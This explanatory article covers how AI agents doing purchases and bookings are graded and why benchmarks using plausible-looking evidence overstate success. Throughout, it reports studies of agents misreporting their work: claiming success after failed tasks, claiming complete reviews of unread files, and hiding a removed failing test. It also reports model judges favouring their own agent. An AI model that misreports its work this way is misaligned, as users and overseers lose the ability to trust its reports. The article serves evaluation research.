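# Grading AI agents by what actually happened: why plausible-looking results mislead benchmarks

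## What can a grader look at when an agent books or buys something?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as a browser or a booking system, to carry out a request. Besides recommending a restaurant, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the delivery site, fill a cart and pay. Several companies now offer agents for such errands, but few customers use them yet. Osmonbekov reported in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (2026) that in the week of Halloween 2026, AI agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of a total of 320 million rides and deliveries.

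Developers and researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and the grader is whatever decides whether the run passed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares three kinds of grader. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they tend to reject good work that doesn't match the expected pattern. Language models used as graders, called model judges, can grade free-form work, but their verdicts vary and need checking against human experts. Human experts set the standard for the other two but are slow and expensive. People and model judges often grade with a rubric, a written list of criteria with descriptions of the score levels.

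Grading is simplest when the task is a question with a known answer. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in several languages, uses a program to tidy up the agent's answer and compare it with the expected one. In other tasks, called write tasks, the agent must change something, for example buy a ticket, move an appointment or cancel a subscription. For these, *LoWAgent* checks the website's database and final page after the agent has stopped. Any change that the agent causes, wanted or not, is a side effect. In a write task, the agent must cause particular side effects and no others, though the task description usually leaves out the second requirement.

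### One dinner, five places to look

Suppose a user asks an agent one morning to order a nut-free dinner for twelve, delivered by 7 pm that day, for no more than $300. Evidence of whether the agent succeeded appears in stages over the day, and a grader can stop checking at any stage.

The first evidence a grader can look at is the final report, the agent's closing message to the user. In it, the agent reports that it ordered dinner for twelve with no nuts, arriving at 6:45 pm, for $286 in total, which covers every condition of the request. But an agent can write the same message while the twelve meals are still in the cart and no order has been placed.

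The transcript, which records the run's messages, tool calls, tool replies and, for a browser agent, screenshots, would show the full cart. A grader can search it for the click on the order button and the confirmation page that followed. Both could be present, and the last screenshot could show a green tick, the restaurant's name and "Arriving by 7:00 pm", even though the order was for the wrong day. This could happen if Thursday's evening slots were full and the order form had moved on to Friday, with the date below the edge of the screenshot. The site would have accepted the order as normal, since people do order ahead. DoorDash's *Group orders without the group chaos* gives a limit of up to five days, depending on the restaurant.

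The recorded state, meaning what the service's own records hold after the run, clearly shows Friday's date. The main distinction in Anthropic's guide is between the transcript and the "outcome", the final state of the environment in which the agent worked. A flight-booking agent may tell the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a similar case, a hotel request that an agent confirmed but never recorded. Anthropic's "outcome" is therefore the recorded state. The real-world outcome, meaning what happens outside the software, is still some hours away.

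An existing order can also be in any of several states. Deliveroo's *Order Events Webhook Callback*, a manual for restaurants that connect their own software to the delivery service, lists five: placed, rejected, accepted, confirmed and canceled. When the agent stops, an order with the right meals, address and Thursday date may still be only "placed", which means the restaurant has not yet agreed to it.

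Fourth, a grader can check whether the restaurant accepted the order. If the restaurant has closed unexpectedly and nobody updated the site, the order goes unanswered. Under the rules in Uber's *Order Integration*, an order is canceled automatically if the store doesn't respond within 11.5 minutes. By then the agent may have reported success and stopped. The same rules require two acceptances for a scheduled order, one for the advance notice and one for the order notice itself, so the order can still fail after the first acceptance.

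The payment can fail at this stage too. Stripe's *Card authorization explained* says that when a customer pays for a delivery by card, the app asks the customer's bank to approve an estimated total before the exact total is known. The bank sets that sum aside, but no money moves until the business requests it, and an approved payment may never go through if someone cancels it or the approval expires. Good Eggs, a food-delivery shop, says in *What happens if my payment is declined* that it fully processes payment only after the order cutoff. If the card fails then, Good Eggs may cancel the whole order, and it cannot arrange a new one for the original delivery window. An agent ordering food for a dinner at seven would then have failed completely, even though its transcript showed no errors.

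Suppose instead that the restaurant accepts the order and the card clears, but the agent typed "nut allergy, no nuts please" into the box for special instructions. Uber asks customers to use a separate allergy field, because the store may be more likely to accommodate the request there. According to Uber's *Introducing New Features for Consumers With Food Allergies*, that field exists only at eligible merchants, whose printed receipts show the request in bold. A note in the ordinary box is less prominent, and DoorDash's *How do I specify special instructions when placing my order?* warns that restaurants may not fulfil such requests. If a cook misses the note and adds cashews to the noodles, twelve meals can arrive at 6:50 pm and within budget, but the task has still failed on its most important condition, the nut allergy.

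Even inspecting the delivered food can't fully establish whether the order was right. A grader can count the twelve boxes and check when they arrived, but can't confirm by looking that a dish is nut-free. Visible cashews would prove a failure, but a dish without them may still contain traces from a shared spoon or from oil used to fry something else. In the UK, the Food Standards Agency's *Allergen guidance for food businesses* treats a "free-from" claim as a guarantee that requires strict control over ingredients, handling and preparation. A kitchen that cannot avoid cross-contamination should tell customers that it cannot provide an allergen-free dish. The best evidence that a meal is nut-free therefore comes partly from how the kitchen works. It is useful for an agent to ask the restaurant about this before ordering, but a photograph of the dinner wouldn't show whether it had.

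### When the grader is wrong

A false pass is a failed run that the grader marks as passed. This happens if the meals are still in the cart but a model judge passes the run based on the final report. A false fail is a good run that the grader rejects, for example when the agent finds a suitable Lebanese dinner but the grader's program accepts only the Thai restaurant that the task's author had in mind.

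A false success is a run in which the agent reports completion but the recorded state shows failure. It becomes a false pass only when the grader accepts the agent's report. The case of the card that fails in the afternoon is not a false success, because the records were in order when the agent made its report.

The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that a grader marks as passed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs of the dinner task, and the grader passes all 60 along with 10 of the 40 failed runs. The grader's false-pass rate is 25%, and the agent's published score is 70% instead of 60%. If a weaker agent fails 80 of 100 runs, a grader with the same false-pass rate passes 20 of those failures, and the published score is 40% instead of 20%. A lenient grader inflates the scores of weak agents most, so the gap between a weak agent and a strong one looks smaller than it is.

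A benchmark can wrongly fail good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The model reached a better result for the user than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure. An airline might not agree with Anthropic about the loophole, so the verdict can depend heavily on whose interests the grader considers.

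### Why a purchase is harder to grade than an answer

Unlike a wrong answer to a test question, a wrong order on a real website sets a kitchen to work and sends out a courier. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a test therefore has to keep the real site but stop orders, applications and reservations from reaching the company's servers. Because these actions can't be undone, the grader also has to look for changes that should not be there. For example, an agent that orders the right dinner twice has met every condition in the request and spent $572. *LoWAgent* checks for extra changes in tasks that imply only one.

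There is also no answer key. In a large city, hundreds of combinations of restaurant and menu would satisfy the user, and reasonable people would disagree about some of them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that many goals on the web can also be reached by several legitimate routes, so a grader that accepts only one sequence of clicks tests whether the agent copied that sequence.

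The shop also changes during the test. The same click can have different results depending on whether the user is logged in, what happened earlier in the session and what other services have changed. The noodles that cost $286 at ten in the morning may cost $309 or be sold out by five. A note meant to make a dinner safe can also push it over budget after the order is placed. DoorDash says some special instructions carry an extra charge, in which case it revises the total and sends a new receipt.

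The store or courier can still cancel an order after the agent places it. Uber's *My order was canceled FAQ* explains that a store may cancel because it has run out of an item, cannot meet an allergy request or has too many orders. In the first two cases, the customer may get a notification and ten minutes to change the order before it cancels automatically. An agent whose run has already ended cannot respond unless someone has built it to wait for such messages. The courier may also cancel after failing to find or reach the customer.

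The agent finishes in minutes, but the dinner is nine hours away, and the business may collect the money even later. Stripe says most card approvals last five to ten days. A grader that scores the run as soon as it ends is predicting whether the dinner will happen. The prediction may be accurate, but that depends on how often restaurants, banks and couriers do what you would expect from the record.

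### What better evidence costs

Each later stage rules out failures that the earlier ones cannot. It also asks more of whoever runs the test.

| Evidence | When it exists | What a grader needs | How well the test repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | End of the run | A few seconds of reading | Anyone can regrade the saved text |
| Transcript and screenshots | End of the run | Long reading, by a person or a model judge | Anyone can regrade the saved files |
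| Recorded state | End of the run, if the service updates at once | Access to the service's records | Well on a simulated service, poorly on a live one |
| Restaurant's acceptance | Minutes to hours later | A real order, or a stand-in for the restaurant | Poorly, since staff and stock differ |
| Food that arrives | Hours or days later | Money, an address and someone to inspect the meal | Never under identical conditions |

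In practice, the most important division in the table is the one in the middle, between imitation services and live ones. Researchers who build their own imitation of a delivery service own its database, can read every field and can reset everything before the next run. On a live service, the company owns the records, and the customer sees only what the company chooses to display. Zhang and colleagues test on live sites and accept that nobody can reproduce a run exactly, because layouts change, companies show different versions to different visitors, and results vary by region and account.

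Uber gives developers a partial substitute for real orders in the form of test stores, where an order needs no payment details and no courier sets out. A tester can follow an order as far as acceptance. However, the tester also plays the restaurant, so nobody else decides whether to accept the order, which is the decision most likely to go wrong.

Repetition matters because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, for which the chance that three runs all succeed is about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. The 98% figure may be the relevant one for a programmer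 who can throw away two bad drafts. It is close to meaningless for the dinner task, because failed attempts can leave behind orders that somebody has to pay for. Estimating either figure from real meals is also expensive, since twenty runs of the dinner task would mean 240 portions and $5,720.

Later evidence has another drawback besides its price. It is better for checking whether dinner came, which the user wants to know, than whether the agent did its job, which the developer wants to know. If the restaurant shut without notice, a grader that waits for the food will fail an agent that made no mistake. If the opening hours were on the page and the agent ignored them, the missing dinner is the agent's fault. The outcome is the same in both cases, but the transcript often shows which one occurred, so it is worth keeping even when something else decides the verdict.

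Benchmarks stop at different points along this chain, usually for defensible reasons. According to Anthropic, WebArena, a benchmark built on imitation websites, checks that an order was actually placed, not just that a confirmation page appeared. ClawBench captures and blocks the last request as it leaves the browser. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests whether agents keep up when the user's situation changes midway, stops earlier still. In one of its shopping tasks, a run passes if the cart holds the right items in the right quantities with no extras, and the agent doesn't have to submit anything. This is a sensible way to test whether the agent understood the request, but the same rule would pass an agent that put the dinner in the cart and still hadn't ordered it by Thursday evening.

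## How often do agents report success when the task has failed?

For most errands, the agent's final report is the only evidence the user reads. A developer testing an agent may ask how often it claims success after a failed run, but a user who has just read "Your dinner is ordered" wants to know how often such a message is false. The answer to the user's question depends partly on how often the agent succeeds, so an agent that misreports nearly half of its failures can still be right about nine times in ten when it claims success.

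### Customer-service and app tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted false successes in two collections of saved runs. The larger one holds 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, in which agents built on eight models dealt with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. A program compared the company's final records with those the task required. It passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730.

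Advani then searched the closing message of each failed run for claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and for admissions or hand-offs, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A run counted as a false success if its message had only claims of completion (616 runs), as an honest failure if it had only admissions or hand-offs (753), and as ambiguous if it had both or neither (361).

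| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failed runs | False successes as a share of reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The last column follows from Advani's counts if the agents reported every true success. In the airline tasks, 45% of the 393 failures is about 177 false successes. Adding the 1,404 true successes gives 1,581 reported successes, about 11% of them false. If customers also took every ambiguous message for a success, the figure would be about 15%.

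Suppose an agent succeeds in a share s of its runs and claims success in a share f of its failures. The share of its success reports that are false is then (1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f). The airline agents succeeded in 78% of runs. An agent that claimed success in the same share of its failures but succeeded in only 30% of runs would be wrong in just over half of its success reports.

The models also differed widely. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Advani found that in its false successes, the Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

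Advani's second collection comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret a closing message. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", and Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended without a verdict. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had written "success". According to the paper's counts, the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their reported successes were false.

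The app figure comes from old agents, built on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The share of failures reported as successes also varied by app, from 65% in the Amazon tasks to 95% in the Spotify tasks. In these false successes, the agent often looked up information such as liked songs or payment cards, changed nothing and declared the task complete. Failed runs where the agent didn't claim success more often included repeated attempts to place an order.

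Some evidence on newer models comes from a very different kind of task. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot and recorded at the end whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 with one control program and 11 of 41 with another. In many of its failed attempts, Opus 5 ran out of time or tool calls before giving a verdict. It wrongly claimed success in 24 of the 50 failed attempts that it did judge. The counts are small, but they suggest that newer models still report false success, and that the difference between models is still large.

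### How far to trust these figures

Advani had a person check 200 of the labelled customer-service runs, and the person agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of them. That is good for such a crude method, but the check left out the ambiguous runs, which were a fifth of all failures.

The phrase search shows that the agent claimed to have completed something in a run that failed, but it doesn't show that the claimed action never happened. Suppose an agent cancels a booking that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel, and then writes "Your booking has been canceled". The message is true, but the run would count as a false success because it failed. The same would apply to the policy loophole that Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench, if the agent reported the booking as done. Such cases may be rare, since the person who checked the labels could read the whole transcript and confirmed 92 of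 100 false successes, but Advani doesn't count them separately.

The low telecom rate is hard to interpret. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act, for instance by changing a setting on the phone and seeing whether it helped, while in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change anything. Advani suggests that agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can check the result, but treats this as a hypothesis because τ²-bench has only one domain of this kind, which produced only 15 false successes.

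Other differences between troubleshooting a phone and issuing a refund, besides who can check the result, could also explain the gap. The phrase lists could contribute too, because they fit refunds and reservations better than repairs. A message such as "your data is working again" would match neither list. This probably can't explain the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the rate would rise only to about 21%. An experiment that varied only whether the customer could check the result would be more convincing.

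### Can a judge or a word count spot a false success?

If a benchmark or a company can't access the recorded state, it may ask a model judge to read the transcript. Advani tested five judges on about 300 of the customer-service runs. The judges read the transcript in full, without the closing message, without any of the agent's own prose, with a checklist, or with an instruction to go through it turn by turn. In another trial, Advani gave three of the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions.

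Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best result in any condition, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, and several results were below 0.5.

Agents' confident language partly misled the judges. Advani compared the judges' scores for runs where the agent falsely claimed success and runs where it admitted failure. The task had failed in both cases, so a perfect judge would have scored them the same, but the judges rated the admitted failures as much more likely to have failed. Removing the closing message only raised Sonnet's score from 0.58 to 0.64, and the judges still often missed the failure in the rest of the transcript.

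Much simpler programs did better than the judges. Advani trained detectors that count words and pairs of words in a transcript, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn which combinations are associated with false success. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Much of their advantage may come from training on labelled runs, since the judges received no examples.

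Two checks suggest that the detectors did not rely mainly on the phrases Advani had used to label the runs. Removing the 30 most informative terms barely changed the result, and a detector trained without the closing messages did almost as well as one trained on them alone.

Advani's estimate of the practical benefit is less reliable. The paper reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, the detector catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the two figures seem to come from test sets with very different shares of false successes. The published rates imply that the share was about 7% in the detector's set and about 45% in the judge's. In the judge's set, even a perfect method that flagged 10% of runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. The detector still ranks runs better than the judge, but comparing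 72% with 13% exaggerates the difference.

The app results are even harder to use. Advani reports an AUROC of 0.95 for detectors and at most 0.54 for judges, but the test contained only failed runs. The agent falsely claimed success in some and honestly reported "fail" in others, so a judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would score about 0.5. The detector was predicting what the agent had written in the status field, which anyone with the database can read. Neither number measures how well a method would pick out the false claims among an agent's reported successes.

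The customer-service detectors also perform worse outside the domain they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one type of detector recovered to about 0.8. Half the runs the detector flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. A delivery company could use such a detector to decide which orders to check first, but it would still need to check them itself.

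### Reports of work that the agent did not do

A final report can also be wrong about the work behind the result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench to measure this. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review a set of 100 to 519 files and write a short brief. The tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a check before a software release, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team. Each set is small enough for the main models tested to handle at once, so an agent could have read every file.

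The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each task. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file had reached the agent. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

A model judge then compared the delivered report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4%. In the remaining runs, the agent admitted that it had not covered everything. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

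In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proof files in full when it had opened only one. Other claims were more subtle. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents. The judge classed this as an omission, though a reader could reasonably disagree about how misleading it was. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each report, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate.

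The files also contained planted defects, such as a fraud alarm that someone had switched off. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The misses came mainly from unread evidence, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time if they had read all the evidence for it and 2% of the time otherwise. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, though their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete. That rate was high partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find.

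In a second experiment, the researchers told six models either to share the work among helper agents or to do it alone. Sharing reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports, which didn't disclose the gap, rose from 81% to 94%. Because fewer reviews were incomplete, the share of all runs with misleading reports still fell from about 46% to about 31%.

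These rates should not be applied to shopping or booking. OverclaimBench has only five tasks, which use large, awkward sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. It also compares the agent's report with the transcript, not with the recorded state, so it can count an overclaim even when the task succeeded. For example, an agent might order a suitable dinner but claim to have compared ten restaurants after looking at only two.

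### Reports to real developers

The studies by Advani and by Smyth and colleagues both used tasks that the researchers set in advance. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports that agents wrote for real software developers, taken from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions. They checked 435 reports against the preceding conversation and tool records. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. Of those 162, 100 had more than one.

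To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them.

- Overstated task success made up 69% of them. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong repository.
- Misreported observations made up 13%. One agent reported that a list had grown from six items to 14, when it had grown to ten.
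- Faulty technical explanations made up 12%, for example a guess about why an audio player was silent, presented as an established cause.
- Misattributed evidence made up 8%. An agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check on the old version.

A few claims fall into more than one category. The percentages cover mistakes that a user noticed, so they may underrepresent kinds that are hard to spot. The coding examples of the wrong repository and the old health check resemble the dinner ordered for Friday. In all three, the action and the confirmation were real but applied to the wrong thing.

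Correcting these problems took a median of three further messages from the user, and about six minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took far longer.

Zhang (2026) reports a much lower figure in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organization Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions, some of which also came from SWE-chat. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, including a wrong number in an otherwise sound report, while Zhang counted only severe cases. For a user deciding whether to check an agent's work, 37% is the better guide to how often there is something to correct.

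Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the unfaithful claims. When they simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for them, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When it followed a procedure that used the four categories to check each claim against the records, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These results are more encouraging than Advani's, but the model was newer, and checking whether the records support a particular sentence may be easier than deciding whether a whole task succeeded.

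### Failing, failing to notice and reporting wrongly

In a false success, the agent fails the task but reports that it succeeded. It may or may not have had evidence of the failure when it wrote the report. An agent might need to get better at the task, check its work better or report more accurately, and a single success rate can't show which.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored task completion and the final report separately. Their agents moved through simulated houses using only camera images and had to end each task by reporting the result. Two models completed the task in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs, but they both completed it and reported the result correctly in only 37.1% and 17.4%, respectively. The second model often reached the goal and then carried on until it ran out of steps.

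Models often fail to notice failures even when they are reviewing another agent's work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models finished software fixes produced by another copy of the same model and asked how likely each one was to work. The models could read the code but not run the tests. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of the fixes worked, Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when 22% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% when 27% worked. Asking the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points but did not eliminate it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found similar overconfidence in eight models carrying out physical tasks. Their forecasts of how much they would complete became more accurate as the task went on but were still too high when it ended. Their estimates of how much they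 had already completed tended to become less accurate in the later stages.

A model that misjudges its work in this way will write false reports even if it reports its beliefs accurately. Other errors are harder to explain as failures to notice, because the correct information was already in the transcript. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as complete and validated, with every citation resolving, one round after receiving feedback that no citations matched. Nine final reports in that part of the benchmark contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion did so. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success.

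None of these measures shows whether an agent meant to deceive. Advani's labels record a mismatch between a message and a database, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming without reference to intent. A transcript can leave the question open even when it contains the correct information. In one of Zhang's cases, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then reported that the integration tests had been converted. The transcript doesn't show whether the agent left out the removal to look successful, judged it unimportant or lost track of it while summarizing. Training that rewards convincing reports could produce the same message without any plan to deceive.

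## How well can people and language models judge a run from its transcript and screenshots?

A grader without access to a live website's records has to work from the transcript, which for a browser agent is mostly a list of clicks and screenshots. Developers have graded web agents this way since early 2024, when *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues) introduced 643 tasks on 15 live sites, such as Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. None of the tasks needed a login.

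People graded the first WebVoyager runs by looking at every screenshot and action, and judged that the researchers' own agent had succeeded in 59.1% of tasks. The researchers also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, as a judge. On 300 of the tasks, it agreed with people 75.3% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot and 85.3% when it saw them all. With all the screenshots, it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, by the researchers' measure. Many later developers let a model do some or all of the grading.

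Scores soon rose to about 90%. The open-source agent Browser Use reported 89%, OpenAI reported 87% for its agent Operator in January 2025, and Google DeepMind reported up to 90.5% for Project Mariner.

### Why the scores fell when people graded harder tasks

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people graded each run, and a third settled any disagreement. Three of the agents had published WebVoyager scores that allow a direct comparison.

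| Agent | Reported on WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 59 points |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45 points |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 26 points |

SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored 30.7%, slightly ahead of Browser Use, Agent-E and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.5 (29.0%). Only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 (56.3%) did clearly better.

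Part of the drop came from the tasks. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and did nothing else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The test conditions were also stricter, because they told the six agents not to use Google Search and stopped the open-source ones after 25 steps.

The grading had also been lenient. As Xue and colleagues note in a blog post, the WebVoyager scores were self-reported, and developers had obtained them in very different ways. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) compared the methods. Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, let a model grade the rest, and had people recheck only the runs the model marked "failure" or "unknown". Because nobody rechecked the passes, this could raise the score but not lower it. Another developer,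 Skyvern, changed a task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars. OpenAI didn't disclose how it graded Operator or which tasks it removed.

Akkil and colleagues then repaired the benchmark and had people grade Operator on it. Operator scored 68.6%, about 18 points below OpenAI's figure. The gap is not all due to grading, because the repaired version replaces many easy tasks and fails any run that finishes on a different website. Several of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, a rival to Operator.

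### How WebJudge grades a run

Xue and colleagues also built a model judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps.

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, meaning the requirements that the task states explicitly. For the dinner order, these would be food for twelve, no nuts, delivery by 7 pm today and a total of no more than $300.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
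3. The model reads the task, the key points, the kept screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

The second step addresses long runs, such as Operator's, which often produced more than 100 screenshots. A judge misses a filter the agent set forty steps earlier if it looks only at the last screenshot, and it tends to lose track of the run if it receives all of them. WebJudge also ignores the agent's final report. Xue and colleagues found that false claims in these reports were a main reason WebVoyager's judge passed runs that had failed, which fits Advani's finding that confident language misleads judges.

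The instructions for the third step are strict about filters. If the user wants something under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails, even though everything the agent found would be within budget. The instructions are lenient elsewhere, and a run can still pass when its search correctly returns no results.

When both used OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs and WebVoyager's judge on 78.7%. WebJudge's agreement ranged from 82.3% on runs by Claude Computer Use 3.7 to 89.3% on runs by Browser Use. A version of WebJudge that uses a small, specially trained model to rate the screenshots reached 87.0%.

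### How false passes change a score

How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to how far it distorts a score. Suppose two judges each disagree with people on 15% of runs. The first makes as many false passes as false failures, so the errors cancel and its score is right. The second makes only false passes, so its score is 15 percentage points too high.

Let p be the agent's true success rate, s the share of good runs that the judge passes, and f the judge's false-pass rate. Good runs add sp to the reported score and failed runs add f(1 − p), so the reported score q is

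q = sp + f(1 − p).

If an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, and a judge passes 90% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones, the reported score is 27% + 14%, or 41%. About a third of the runs that pass are failures.

Rearranging gives q = f + (s − f)p, and therefore

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) gives the true rate of 30%. Using this correction requires estimating s and f by comparing the judge with careful human grades on a sample of runs. If f were actually 25% instead of 20%, a reported 41% would mean a true rate of about 25%, not 30%. Dividing by s − f also magnifies chance variation. With 300 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points on the reported score and 8 points on the corrected one, even if s and f are known exactly.

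The judge ranks two agents correctly when it passes the same share of successful runs (s) and the same share of failed runs (f) for both. The order can change when f differs. Suppose agent A succeeds in 35% of runs and its failures mostly end on an error page, so the judge passes 10% of them. Agent B succeeds in 30% of runs, but its failures end on pages that look right, so the judge passes 25% of them. If the judge passes 90% of successful runs for both agents, A scores 38% and B scores 44.5%.

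The results for WebJudge suggest that f does differ between agents. Xue and colleagues don't list false-pass rates by agent, but you can calculate them from their other figures. The judge's rate of disagreement with people is false passes plus false fails, and the amount by which its score is too high is false passes minus false fails, so adding these two figures and halving the result gives false passes as a share of all runs.

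| Agent | Score from people | WebJudge with GPT-4o | Implied f | WebJudge with o4-mini | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 16% | 30.0% | 10% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 21% | 26.0% | 5% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 14% | 24.0% | 6% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 14% | 27.0% | 9% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 28% | 47.3% | 10% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 37% | 58.3% | 17% |

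When WebJudge used GPT-4o, it passed more than a third of Operator's failures but only about a seventh of Agent-E's. A likely reason is that a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, which can leave a normal-looking page of slightly wrong results. The strongest agent also gained the most points under this judge. The four weakest agents were within three points of each other, and each version of the judge ranked them differently.

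A model may also favour its own agent when it acts as judge. He and colleagues ran their agent with three different models and had each model grade all the runs. GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each gave the highest score to the agent built on itself. The Claude agent ranked last under the other two judges but scored 61.6% with Claude as judge, about six points ahead of the others.

### When fixed rules do worse than a judge

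Xue and colleagues also tried WebJudge on AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 runs for testing graders. The runs come from five web benchmarks, with agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Experts labelled each run. The main measure of a grader is precision, the share of the runs it passes that the experts also passed.

| Grader | Precision |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own fixed rules | 83.8% |
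| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% |
| WebJudge with the small trained model | 75.7% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o reading a text version of the page | 69.8% |
| An earlier judge, Autonomous Evaluation | 67.6% |

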